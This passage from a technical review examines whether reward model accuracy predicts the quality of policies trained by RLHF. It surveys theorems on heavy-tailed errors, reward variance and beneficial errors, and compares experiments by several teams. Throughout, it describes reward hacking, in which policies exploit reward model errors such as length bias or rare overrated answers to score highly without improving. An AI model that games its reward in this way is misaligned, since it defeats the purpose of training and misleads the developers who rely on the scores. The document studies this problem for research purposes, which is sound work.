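With the heavy tail, a policy that aims for rarer and more extreme answers can make the same gain in proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, while with the light tail the KL divergence required stays near 10.

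The result carries over to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true reward is light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero also keeps the average true reward near its starting value. The proxy reward can then grow without limit while the true reward does not improve. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

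The result is much better when the error has light tails and is independent of the true reward. If the true reward also has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. The normal errors in the noise calculations are an example, because the true gain there was $s^2/\beta$.

Kwa and colleagues get similar results when they replace the KL penalty with a rule that accepts only answers scoring above a threshold, which is close to best-of-n with a large n. When the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, raising the threshold eventually selects answers for their errors alone, and their average true reward returns to that of the original policy. These results also depend on the errors being independent of the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues concede that real errors seem not to be.

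You can't tell from a reward model's accuracy whether its errors have light or heavy tails. If a model has normal errors and 75% accuracy, giving one answer in 10,000 a heavy-tailed error instead changes the order of at most 0.02% of pairs. Accuracy therefore changes by at most 0.02 percentage points, and measuring it that precisely would take about 18 million pairs.

Even 100% pairwise accuracy does not guarantee that training on a reward model will raise the true reward much. Suppose the true reward is normally distributed and the reward model returns its exponential. The reward model ranks every pair correctly, but its scores follow a log-normal distribution, which is heavy-tailed. A policy can therefore get a very high average score by very occasionally giving an answer with an extremely high reward, while its average true reward hardly changes. Best-of-n would be unaffected because it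 uses only the order of the scores.

A bounded reward prevents the problem, so a builder can clip the scores. Clipping only the most extreme scores barely changes accuracy.

The proof also doesn't show that training would find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed KL penalty, it is more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence both grow, and the true reward may then grow too. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. They argue that once the proxy reward is very high, a policy gains more from making its rare exploits more extreme than from keeping its ordinary answers good.

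### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can also fail by giving the policy too little to learn from. Razin and colleagues analyse how long policy gradient takes to raise the average true reward by a chosen amount.

Take a policy with one adjustable number, called a logit, for each answer, where a higher logit means a higher probability. Without a KL penalty, policy gradient changes the logit of answer $y$ at the rate

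$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability and $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. If all the likely answers have nearly the same score, every term is close to zero and the policy hardly moves.

Their first theorem turns this into a minimum training time for any language model that writes one token at a time:

$$t \;\ge\; \frac{C}{(\text{average reward variance})^{1/3}}$$

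The constant $C$ depends on the desired gain, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. A small initial gradient implies slow training only if the gradient doesn't grow quickly. Razin and colleagues rule out quick growth by showing that low variance makes the higher derivatives small too.

Reward variance can be low at any accuracy. In the wine-stain example, the true reward ranks A, B and C above the answer about vineyards. Imagine a reward model that scores them 0.001, 0, −0.001 and −1. Its ranking is perfect. But if the policy almost never writes about vineyards, it sees only differences of a thousandth. It then learns to favour A 1,000 times more slowly than if the gaps between A, B and C were 1,000 times as wide. (The theorem guarantees only a factor of 100 here, so the real slowdown can be much worse than the bound.)

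Multiplying all scores by a constant above 1 would speed up training if the gradients were exact. But a real training run estimates the gradient from a sample of answers, and Razin and colleagues warn that larger scores also amplify the noise in that estimate. In their preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the trends.

The paper's second theorem shows that a very inaccurate reward model can train a policy faster than a perfectly accurate one. Suppose, in a reversal of the opening example, the reward model ranks the best of the 1,000 answers first and the other 999 backwards. Only the 999 pairs that include the best answer are in the right order, so accuracy is 0.2%. If the best answer scores 1 and all the others score close to −1, policy gradient pushes the policy towards the best answer in time at most proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is that answer's initial probability. The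 same model would do very badly under best-of-16, returning the best answer 1.6% of the time and otherwise the worst of the 16, for a mean true reward of 0.07.

In the general version, for almost any two attainable accuracies, including two equal ones, some reward model with the first accuracy trains a policy arbitrarily slowly and some reward model with the second trains one fast. With only a few answers, some accuracies may be unattainable, so it is worth checking a target accuracy before setting it. For example, if three answers tie in true reward, a reward model can order all three of their pairs correctly, or one, or none, but not exactly two.

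The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose salt and vinegar work equally well on the stain, and one reward model gives a high score only to the salt answer while another gives a high score only to the vinegar answer. A policy that already suggests salt fairly often but almost never vinegar will learn quickly from the salt model. It may learn arbitrarily slowly from the vinegar model, because almost all of its answers get the same score. The vinegar model is better for a policy with the opposite habits, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for both policies.

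These theorems all assume a simplified form of training, with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The results on inaccurate models and on different policies also assume a "tabular" policy, which has a separate logit for every answer, so learning about one answer doesn't generalize to similar ones. The guarantee of fast learning holds only with a very weak KL penalty. For the 1,000 answers, with true rewards rescaled to run from −1 to 1 and a desired gain of 0.5, the penalty's coefficient must be below about $3.5 \times 10^{-8}$. Fast learning may be possible with stronger penalties, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

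Razin and colleagues still see value in accuracy, because more accurate reward models are usually less prone to reward hacking, in which the policy earns high scores without giving better answers. Their theorem describes the early part of training, where the speed of improvement matters most. Developers commonly stop after a few passes over the prompts to avoid reward hacking. The team's experiments on language models found the same pattern as the theorem, and also included longer runs where reward hacking set in.

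### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

If equally accurate reward models can have such different effects on the policy, some ranking errors must matter more than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation for the logits to classify errors as harmful, benign or beneficial, according to their effect on policy gradient.

A reward model can do harm by giving a bad answer a top score, which leads to reward hacking. A middling score can also do harm if the policy produces the bad answer much more often than the best one. Each answer's logit changes in proportion to its advantage times its current probability, so the bad answer's logit rises faster than the best answer's, and the policy gets stuck on the bad answer for a while.

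An error in an answer's score is usually harmless if the score stays below the policy's average, because the answer tends to lose probability whether it scores −0.5 or −0.9. The exception is the best answer, because the policy needs to find it.

Errors on very unlikely answers are also harmless, but only for a limited time. Shang and colleagues prove that such errors change the policy by at most a chosen amount if the answers' initial probability is low enough. This limit on the probability shrinks exponentially with training time. Suppose scores are off by up to 2 and the answers share no features. To keep the policies trained with and without the errors within 1% of each other, the initial probability must be below about 1 in 2 million for one unit of training time, and below 1 in 49 billion for two. The misplaced answer among the 1,000 similarly does no harm under light optimisation but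 becomes disastrous when optimisation is heavy.

The surprising group is the helpful errors. In one of their examples, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8, and all the others have −1. Suppose there is just one bad answer and the policy starts with these probabilities:

| Answer | True reward | Initial probability | Score with a helpful error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1% | 1 |
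| Mediocre | 0.8 | 60% | −1 |
| Bad | −1 | 39% | −1 |

When the policy trains on the true reward, the average score starts at 0.10. The best answer has the larger advantage, 0.90 against 0.70, but the mediocre answer is 60 times as likely, so the mediocre answer's logit rises 47 times as fast. The policy shifts toward the mediocre answer, and the probability of the best one falls from 1% to about 0.03%. Almost all scores are then 0.8, so reward variance is close to zero and learning nearly stops. In a numerical solution of the equation, the best answer takes more than 10,000 units of training time to reach a probability of 50%.

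If the mediocre answer's score is changed to −1, the reward model no longer separates it from the bad answer, and accuracy drops from 100% to 67%. But only the best answer now has an above-average score, and its probability reaches 50% after about 36 units.

Whether this error helps depends on how long training lasts. With the true reward, the policy's average true reward passes 0.7 after about 6 units of training time, then stalls just below 0.8. With the error, the average first dips slightly and takes about 38 units to catch up. A developer who stops after 20 units is therefore better off with the true reward. Shang and colleagues prove that, if the best answer starts out rare enough, training with the true reward can take arbitrarily longer than training with the error to get close to the best reward. Still, a policy that quickly gets close to 0.8 may be good enough.

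The calculation also treats the answers as unrelated. In a language model, good answers tend to resemble each other, and training on one raises the probability of the others. Shang and colleagues show that if the best and the mediocre answer share features, a policy drawn to the mediocre one can still reach the best. If their features point in opposite directions, the delay is even longer and the policy may never reach the best answer. It would therefore be risky to deliberately give decent answers bad scores without knowing which answers share features.

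### How common such reward models are

An existence proof uses the worst or best reward model with a given accuracy, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces either. If errors are independent and normally distributed, best-of-1,000 selection with a 75% accurate reward model still raises true reward by 2.3 standard deviations. The 99.8% accurate model does worse than random selection in the best-of-1,000 case because its one error is in the worst possible place. Severe errors may still matter more than their share of all errors suggests, because optimisation selects for answers with high scores, including those the reward model overrates.

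Kwa and colleagues looked directly for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia-1.4B and the other Starling-7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by Llama-7B-chat. On the Llama texts, Starling's scores looked approximately normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. On random tokens, the Pythia model's scores also looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous.

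Since sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also used an adversarial search to find text with unusually high scores. The best result scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35. By their numbers, that would raise the average score by only about 0.02.

Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but results for two early open models may not hold for later ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an Alignment Forum post on the same theorems, predicts that heavy tails will be much more likely when rewards come from open-ended environments and real-world outcomes.

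There is also evidence that policies can get stuck on mediocre answers. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two formatting constraints and compared two rewards. One gave half a point for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When the policy started out much better at one constraint, it sometimes learned only that one with partial credit but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. In other cases with a similarly uneven start, it learned both quickly with partial credit, and the all-or-nothing reward failed. Even with both rewards fully specified, the policy's initial probabilities of satisfying the constraints were not enough to predict which reward would work better.

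## Experiments that optimise policies against reward models of known accuracy

Experimenters optimise the same policy against several reward models of different accuracy and measure the true reward of each resulting policy. This shows what usually happens at a given accuracy, whereas the proofs establish what can happen. Three such experiments from 2024 and 2025 seem to disagree. Wen and colleagues found that more accurate reward models usually give better policies. Razin and colleagues built a perfectly accurate reward model, but the policy improved more slowly with it than with most of their inaccurate ones. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models work best.

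### Ninety comparisons from ten reward models

Wen and colleagues trained their ten reward models on about 105,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets. The label flips were nested, so the training sets with 10% and 30% of their labels reversed differed on 20% of the labels. They then optimised Llama-3-instruct-8B against each reward model using best-of-n with n = 1,280 and, separately, PPO with no KL penalty. Each reward model served as the true reward for the policies optimised against the other nine.

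Their outcome measure is the share of the possible gain that survives when the proxy replaces the true reward:

$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{true}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average true reward, $\pi_0$ is the initial policy, and the other two policies come from optimising the proxy and the true reward with identical settings. If the initial policy averages 1.0, optimising the true reward brings it to 3.0 and optimising the proxy brings it to 2.5, the retained gain is 75%. A negative value means that optimisation made the policy worse than it was at the start. (The paper's name for this is the "normalised drop ratio", and it treats the ratio as a measure of regret, although a high value means low regret.)

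They measured accuracy on the answer pairs in RewardBench and optimised the policies on the same prompts. Accuracy and retained gain were clearly related:

| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Higher accuracy goes with higher retained gain | 83% of the time | 73% of the time |

The last row is this report's own calculation from Kendall's tau. It means that under best-of-n, in 83% of pairs of cases, the case with the more accurate proxy keeps more of the gain.

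Wen and colleagues call this correlation weak, which seems harsh for 0.75. But accuracy is less useful for picking the single best reward model than the correlations suggest. For each true reward, they took the most accurate of the nine proxies and found where its policy ranked among the nine. They then averaged one divided by that rank across the true rewards. The result would be 1 if the most accurate proxy always gave the best policy, and 0.31 if accuracy were useless. It was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, where the PPO figure is close to the 0.5 that would result if the policy always ranked second.

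All 90 PPO comparisons come from ten policies, so the correlations are less certain than they would be with 90 independent comparisons. In a separate test of KL penalties, the same reward models with no penalty gave a rank correlation of 0.48 instead of 0.61, so differences of 0.1 between two set-ups mean little. Larger penalties gave 0.67 (at a coefficient of 0.05) and 0.63 (at 0.1). Wen and colleagues suggest that a penalised policy stays closer to its starting point and is easier to predict. But larger penalties also made the most accurate proxy a worse choice, as its mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 to 0.38.

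### Different outcomes at exactly the same accuracy

If model A is the truth and model B the proxy, accuracy is the share of pairs that both rank in the same order. Swapping their roles doesn't change this share, so the 90 cases contain only 45 different comparisons of rankings, each with two outcomes. Wen and colleagues plotted accuracy and retained gain for every combination. Retained gain did change when the roles were swapped, and its values were more extreme under PPO.

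The spread in retained gain among reward models of equal accuracy isn't reported, but the correlations allow a rough estimate. If the relationship is linear, a Pearson correlation of 0.75 means that the standard deviation of retained gain at equal accuracy is 66% of the overall standard deviation. For PPO it is 77%.

The errors also did not always behave like the independent normal noise assumed in the earlier calculations. With such noise, drawing more answers always raises the true reward of the selected one. This roughly matched the results when the model trained on clean labels served as the truth, where the true reward hardly dropped as n grew. When the model trained with 15% of labels flipped served as the truth, the true reward eventually fell for nearly all the proxies, including some about as accurate as proxies that did fine in the first case. Selection must have been picking answers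 that the proxy badly overrated, so the errors probably had heavier tails or were larger among high-scoring answers.

This comparison changes the "true reward" as well as the proxies. Wu found that flipped labels make a reward model rely more on answer length. A "true reward" trained on flipped labels may have odd preferences that no proxy shares, in which case a proxy can fail without being a worse reward model in any way people would care about.

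### Which answers to compare

On-policy accuracy seems the obvious choice for predicting the outcome of training. Wen and colleagues tested this by building new test sets, each with answers from one language model. These are the rank correlations with retained gain:

| Source of the answers | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's own mixture | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Llama3-8B (the policy itself) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
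| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Accuracy measured on the policy's own answers had the highest correlation for PPO and the lowest for best-of-n. Neither result is reliable, because the figures for single models vary by 0.03 to 0.05 when the answers are resampled. In this experiment, on-policy accuracy was not a much better predictor than off-policy accuracy.

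The quality of the compared answers mattered more. Wen and colleagues sorted many answers to each prompt by true reward, then drew the chosen and rejected answers from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, accuracy was most predictive when the chosen answer came from the middle of the ranking and the rejected one from lower down. For PPO, it was most predictive when the chosen answer came from near the top and the rejected one from the middle. Their explanation is that PPO optimises harder, so the policy ends up producing high-ranking answers and the reward model has to rank those answers correctly. This makes sense for PPO but is less convincing for best-of-n, because the best of 1,280 answers is also an extreme answer.

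It also matters which prompts are used to measure accuracy. Under best-of-n, accuracy on maths prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with retained gain on maths prompts, while accuracy on the other four categories had correlations of 0.24 to 0.34. Under PPO, accuracy on maths prompts was the worst predictor of the gain on maths prompts (0.15), and accuracy on safety prompts was the best (0.31). Best-of-n handles each prompt separately, whereas PPO updates one set of parameters for all prompts, so what the policy learns on one kind of prompt affects its answers to the others.

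### More answers per prompt

With five answers to a prompt, there are ten pairs to rank instead of one. Wen and colleagues found that using five answers raised the rank correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Of the nine measures they tried on these answers, a rank statistic called Chatterjee's $\xi$ was the most predictive, reaching 0.68 for best-of-n and 0.69 for PPO. The gains were small but consistent across nearly all the ranking measures.

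For a fixed total number of answers, having more answers per prompt was generally better than having more prompts, and the advantage shrank as the test set grew. But annotators are paid for comparisons, and ranking five answers takes several comparisons. Wen and colleagues simulated noisy annotators and fixed the number of comparisons instead. Extra answers per prompt still helped for best-of-n, with quickly diminishing returns, but made no significant difference for PPO.

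Calibration error, the gap between a reward model's predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies, barely predicted the outcome, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO.

### Reward models trained on the policy's own answers

Razin and colleagues varied the source of the training pairs and left the labels clean. Their policy was Pythia-2.8B, a language model first fine-tuned on example answers. They trained five reward models from it on the same 33,135 prompts. Depending on the reward model, 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts were paired with two answers sampled from the policy, and the rest kept their original UltraFeedback answers. ArmoRM, the stand-in for the true reward, labelled all the pairs.

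The sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts. It is still perfectly accurate, but it leaves the policy practically nothing to learn on those prompts.

They put all the rewards on one scale by dividing each by its standard deviation over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. This makes the total variance 1, so the "reward variance" in the table is the share of a reward model's variance that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. Only that share can affect the policy's training, because RLOO compares answers to the same prompt.

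| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Place in true gain after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3rd |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2nd |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1st |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4th |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6th |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5th |
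| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% | not ranked |

The last column is inferred from the rank correlations that Razin and colleagues report, since only one order of the six models fits them. An epoch in their software covers half of the prompts, so this is the order after only about 4,100 prompts.

The reward model that produced the best policy had 64% on-policy accuracy. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy even worked better than training directly on the true reward, ArmoRM. The variance column suggests that this is because three quarters of ArmoRM's variation is between prompts, which can't help the policy choose an answer, while most of the better proxies' variation is between answers to the same prompt.

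### What predicted the early gain

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment four times with changes: a smaller policy (Pythia-1B), the smaller policy with its first fine-tuning done on UltraFeedback, a different true reward, and a different way of scaling the rewards. These are the rank correlations with the gain in true reward after one epoch:

| Experiment | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined |
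|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.71 | 0.20 | −0.54 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.54 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.09 | 0.37 | −0.77 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B, other true reward | 0.60 | 0.77 | −0.60 | 0.71 |
| Pythia-1B, other scaling | 0.31 | 0.54 | −0.37 | 0.71 |

With only six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so no single correlation here proves much. Reward variance had a much higher correlation than on-policy accuracy in the main experiment, but on-policy accuracy had the higher correlation in three of the four repeats.

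The gap between the two correlations in the main experiment also comes entirely from the squeezed model. Variance and on-policy accuracy rank the five trained reward models in the same order, so both have a rank correlation of 0.6 with the true gain. The squeezed model has the highest accuracy and the lowest variance, and adding it raises the correlation for variance to 0.71 and lowers the one for accuracy to 0.20. This shows that accuracy and variance can rank reward models differently, but not how often they do so for models trained in the normal way. Razin and colleagues say that the relationship depends on which reward models one includes.

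Off-policy accuracy had a more consistent correlation, which was negative in all five experiments. The reward model trained only on off-policy pairs always had the highest off-policy accuracy of the trained models, but the same backward reasoning implies that it came last in all five experiments, behind even the squeezed model.

### Longer training

The early lead of the inaccurate reward models didn't last. Razin and colleagues trained for six epochs, or three passes over the prompts. When they trained on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner than when they trained on ArmoRM itself, and in some runs it fell because of reward hacking. Reward models with high off-policy accuracy and low on-policy accuracy were the most prone to reward hacking.

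Policies trained against accurate reward models also usually reached the same gain in true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the initial policy. Which reward model is better can therefore depend on whether one compares policies after the same number of updates or at the same KL divergence. A developer would compare by updates if the compute budget is fixed, or by KL divergence if the concern is damage to the policy's other abilities.

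*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar reversal in creative writing. It compares reward models that write out their judgments in words, and uses a stronger one as the true reward. The trained reward models were substantially more accurate than the off-the-shelf versions. But when a trained and an off-the-shelf version were each used to train a policy, the policy that had been ahead fell behind late in training.

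### Public reward models and six policies

Razin and colleagues also trained six policies against four public reward models for two epochs. Each cell shows the gain in true reward, in standard deviations, with the reward model's on-policy accuracy in brackets:

| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 (70.0%) | 0.176 (70.0%) | 0.173 (70.5%) | 0.108 (63.9%) |
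| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 (73.5%) | 0.140 (72.0%) | 0.131 (74.1%) | 0.094 (64.3%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 (73.7%) | 0.280 (71.6%) | 0.320 (73.7%) | 0.274 (67.6%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 (76.3%) | 0.248 (73.6%) | 0.248 (75.6%) | 0.243 (67.4%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 (75.8%) | 0.105 (73.1%) | 0.097 (75.1%) | 0.101 (64.7%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 (74.3%) | 0.096 (71.4%) | 0.091 (73.0%) | 0.094 (65.1%) |

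No reward model was best for every policy, as the theorem about different initial policies predicts. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all six policies, and training against it raised the policy's score under the reward model the most. But it was also the least accurate on-policy, and it gave the smallest gain in true reward for four of the six. When a reward model has high variance but low accuracy, the policy learns quickly but mostly learns the wrong things.

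RM-Tulu-V2-8B had the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback answers, at 86%, but was the best choice for only one policy. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the highest RewardBench score and was best for four. Choosing by on-policy accuracy would have found the best reward model for three policies, with a tie for first place on a fourth. These counts are uncertain because many of the gaps between reward models for the same policy are no larger than the variation between runs, and switching from RLOO to GRPO moved GRM-Llama-3.2-3B from third place to last on Pythia-1B.

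Shang and colleagues, several of whom were also on that team, later ran a larger version of the experiment with 13 public reward models and four policies, again using ArmoRM as the ground truth. The rank correlation between accuracy and true gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. They measured accuracy on UltraFeedback examples, so the result is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which off-policy accuracy also predicted gain poorly.

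They also tried a "harm-aware" accuracy based on their theory of reward errors. It doesn't count a wrong ranking as a mistake if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. Suppose the policy's average score is 1.5, and the reward model gives 0.8 to a rejected answer and 0.5 to the preferred one. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because policy gradient will usually make the rejected answer less likely anyway. This measure typically predicted the outcome better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4. Giving more weight to answers that the policy is likely to produce didn't consistently help.

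### The accuracy paradox

Chen and colleagues used older and much smaller models. Their policies were three sizes of T5, a language model from 2019, trained to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models judged relevance, factuality and completeness. All were based on Longformer, a network designed for long texts.

To vary accuracy, they saved each reward model at different points in its training:

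| Task | Training steps | Accuracy of the reward models | Accuracy of the final judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2 to 2,852 | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2 to 1,256 | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 30 to 5,730 | 44–70% | 70.9% |

They then trained the policies with PPO and scored them with independent reward models. They report that, on all three tasks and for all three policy sizes, the best policy came from a reward model of moderate accuracy. They argue that very accurate reward models lead to overfitting, while moderately accurate ones keep training stable and let the policy explore.

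The design can't support that explanation, because the checkpoints differed in more than accuracy. A reward model trained for more steps usually also gives more confident and more widely spread scores. Chen and colleagues measured such differences. On relevance, the best reward model gave higher and more variable rewards than the most accurate one. On factuality, its rewards were higher and less variable, and on completeness they were lower and more variable. Any of these differences could affect the policy.

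Some of the accuracies are also hard to interpret because they are the share of correct classifications, not of correctly ordered pairs. A factuality model that scores 64% after two training steps has almost certainly learned nothing yet, and probably gives nearly every passage the more common label.

Chance alone could produce much of the paradox. If there were ten checkpoints and accuracy made no difference, the most accurate one would give the best policy one time in ten, and one of intermediate accuracy would do so eight times in ten. Chen and colleagues list a single random seed and picked out the top-performing policies at regular intervals, so luck could have had a large effect on their results. They also stopped a run when its KL divergence passed a threshold, so different reward models may have trained their policies for different lengths of time.

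The judges' errors further obscure the results. If a judge misclassifies 30% of passages at random, a true improvement of 10 percentage points in relevance appears as 4 points. And since the judges were barely more accurate than the best reward models, their judgments could hardly show whether a policy had surpassed the reward model that trained it.

There seems to be no direct replication of the paradox. The closest later evidence supports only its weaker half, that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a better policy, and not the idea that a developer should prefer a mediocre reward model. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the training of Nvidia's reasoning models, a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily give a better policy on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality. But the largest reward model, with 72 billion parameters, gave the best policy. The one with 7 billion tended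 to reward longer answers, and the policy learned to write them.

### Why the three experiments differ

| | Wen and colleagues | Razin and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How accuracy varied | Share of flipped labels | Source of the training pairs | Number of training steps |
| What probably changed with it | Size of the scores, length bias | Reward variance | Confidence and average level of the scores |
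| Where they measured accuracy | RewardBench, plus sampled answers | On-policy and off-policy | Classification of labelled test answers |
| Length of optimisation | Best-of-1,280, and PPO without a KL penalty | Half a pass to three passes, with a KL penalty | Up to a KL threshold |

None of the teams varied accuracy alone. Wen and colleagues came closest, since their reward models share a starting point, an architecture and a set of training pairs. But Wu's measurements show that flipping labels also shrinks the gaps between scores. The less accurate reward models in Wen's experiment therefore probably also gave PPO a weaker signal, which may explain part of the correlation of 0.61. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so this problem doesn't affect its correlation of 0.75.

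The different ways the studies varied accuracy also explain their disagreement about on-policy answers. Reversing labels damages a reward model on every kind of answer, so the models that Wen and colleagues trained should get worse both on-policy and off-policy, and either accuracy can serve as a predictor. When Razin and colleagues replaced UltraFeedback answers with the policy's own, on-policy accuracy rose and off-policy accuracy fell. Comparing reward models from different developers is closer to the second case, because those models learned from different data.

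How well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy quality can depend heavily on the benchmark used to measure accuracy. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies against 17 reward models and compared the results with the reward models' accuracy on two multilingual benchmarks. Accuracy on CARE explained over 60% of the variance in policy quality, while accuracy on M-RewardBench explained less than 10%.

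The range of accuracies also matters. Wen and colleagues trained another ten reward models on growing portions of their data instead of flipping labels, and accuracy correlated much less strongly with the outcome under best-of-n than it did across reward models of different sizes. They suspect that the reward models were too similar in accuracy. The five trained models of Razin and colleagues span only 7 points of on-policy accuracy, so other properties could easily decide their order. If one of them had been 90% accurate, it might well have produced the best policy despite a lower variance.

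Finally, the experiments stopped optimising at different points. Training for only half a pass over the prompts favours reward models that improve the policy quickly. Best-of-1,280 and unpenalised PPO optimise much harder against the proxy and find more answers that it overrates, so their results suffer from reward model errors that early training never reaches.

### What a stand-in for human judgment can't show

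The accuracies in these experiments, such as the 66% against ArmoRM, can't be converted into accuracies on human labels. ArmoRM is a single model that always labels a given pair the same way, so the ceilings from label disagreement don't apply.

When a policy exploits a bias that the proxy shares with the stand-in, such as a length bias, the true reward appears to rise, so these experiments probably understate overoptimisation. The problem should grow as training continues, because the policy's answers become less like the stand-in's training data. The stand-in's scores then become less reliable when they are most needed to detect reward hacking.

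As a partial check, Shang and colleagues also had a GPT model compare the final answers, and found similar trends. But AI judges may share biases that people don't have.

None of the three teams had people compare the final policies. Such a comparison would cost much less than using human labels throughout, because a policy needs judging only once, after training. If people prefer one policy's answers 55% of the time, about 800 independent comparisons are enough to detect this preference in four out of five attempts.

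## Experiments that track accuracy as the policy moves away from its starting point

The on-policy accuracies in those experiments were measured on answers the policy gave before training. Training changes the policy's answers, so a reward model that ranks 75% of pairs correctly at the start may rank far fewer correctly after a thousand updates.

### Why accuracy falls during optimisation

One cause of the falling accuracy is that the policy starts writing answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why more data from the initial policy doesn't solve this. A reward model usually can't match the true reward everywhere, so training finds the best compromise for the answers it was trained on. Similarly, the straight line that best fits one stretch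 of a curve is not the best fit for the next. Once the policy has moved, a different compromise would be better, even if the reward model had learned from unlimited comparisons of the initial policy's answers.

The policy also moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, but this needn't lower accuracy. For the idealised policy from the noise calculations, with independent normal errors, optimisation raises the average error but leaves the spread of the errors and of the true rewards unchanged. The increase in the average cancels out when two answers are compared, so a reward model that starts at 75% accuracy stays at 75% on pairs of this policy's answers, however far the policy moves.

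Best-of-n, by contrast, leaves closer pairs to rank. The winners all have high proxy scores, so the gaps between their scores are small compared with the errors. In the same normal model, 75% accuracy on random pairs falls to about 66% on pairs of best-of-16 winners. A trained policy may also become more uniform in quality. If the spread of true reward halves while the errors stay the same size, accuracy drops from 75% to 65%. The training experiments below don't separate this effect from the effect of unfamiliar answers.

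### Gao's curves

The standard picture of overoptimisation comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Working at OpenAI with GPT-3 models, they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the true reward and labelled 100,000 pairs of the policy's answers with it. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and, separately, PPO without a KL penalty.

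They plotted the gain in true reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n, they computed the KL divergence as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Two curves fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A larger $\alpha$ makes the gain rise faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes it peak and decline sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted results up to n = 60,000 well. The reinforcement learning curve probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

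To find the peak of the best-of-n curve, set its derivative to zero:

$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

The maximum score occurs at a distance of $\alpha/2\beta$, though a figure caption in the paper gives this value as the maximum score itself. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gain peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The gain returns to zero at $d = 5$, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt.

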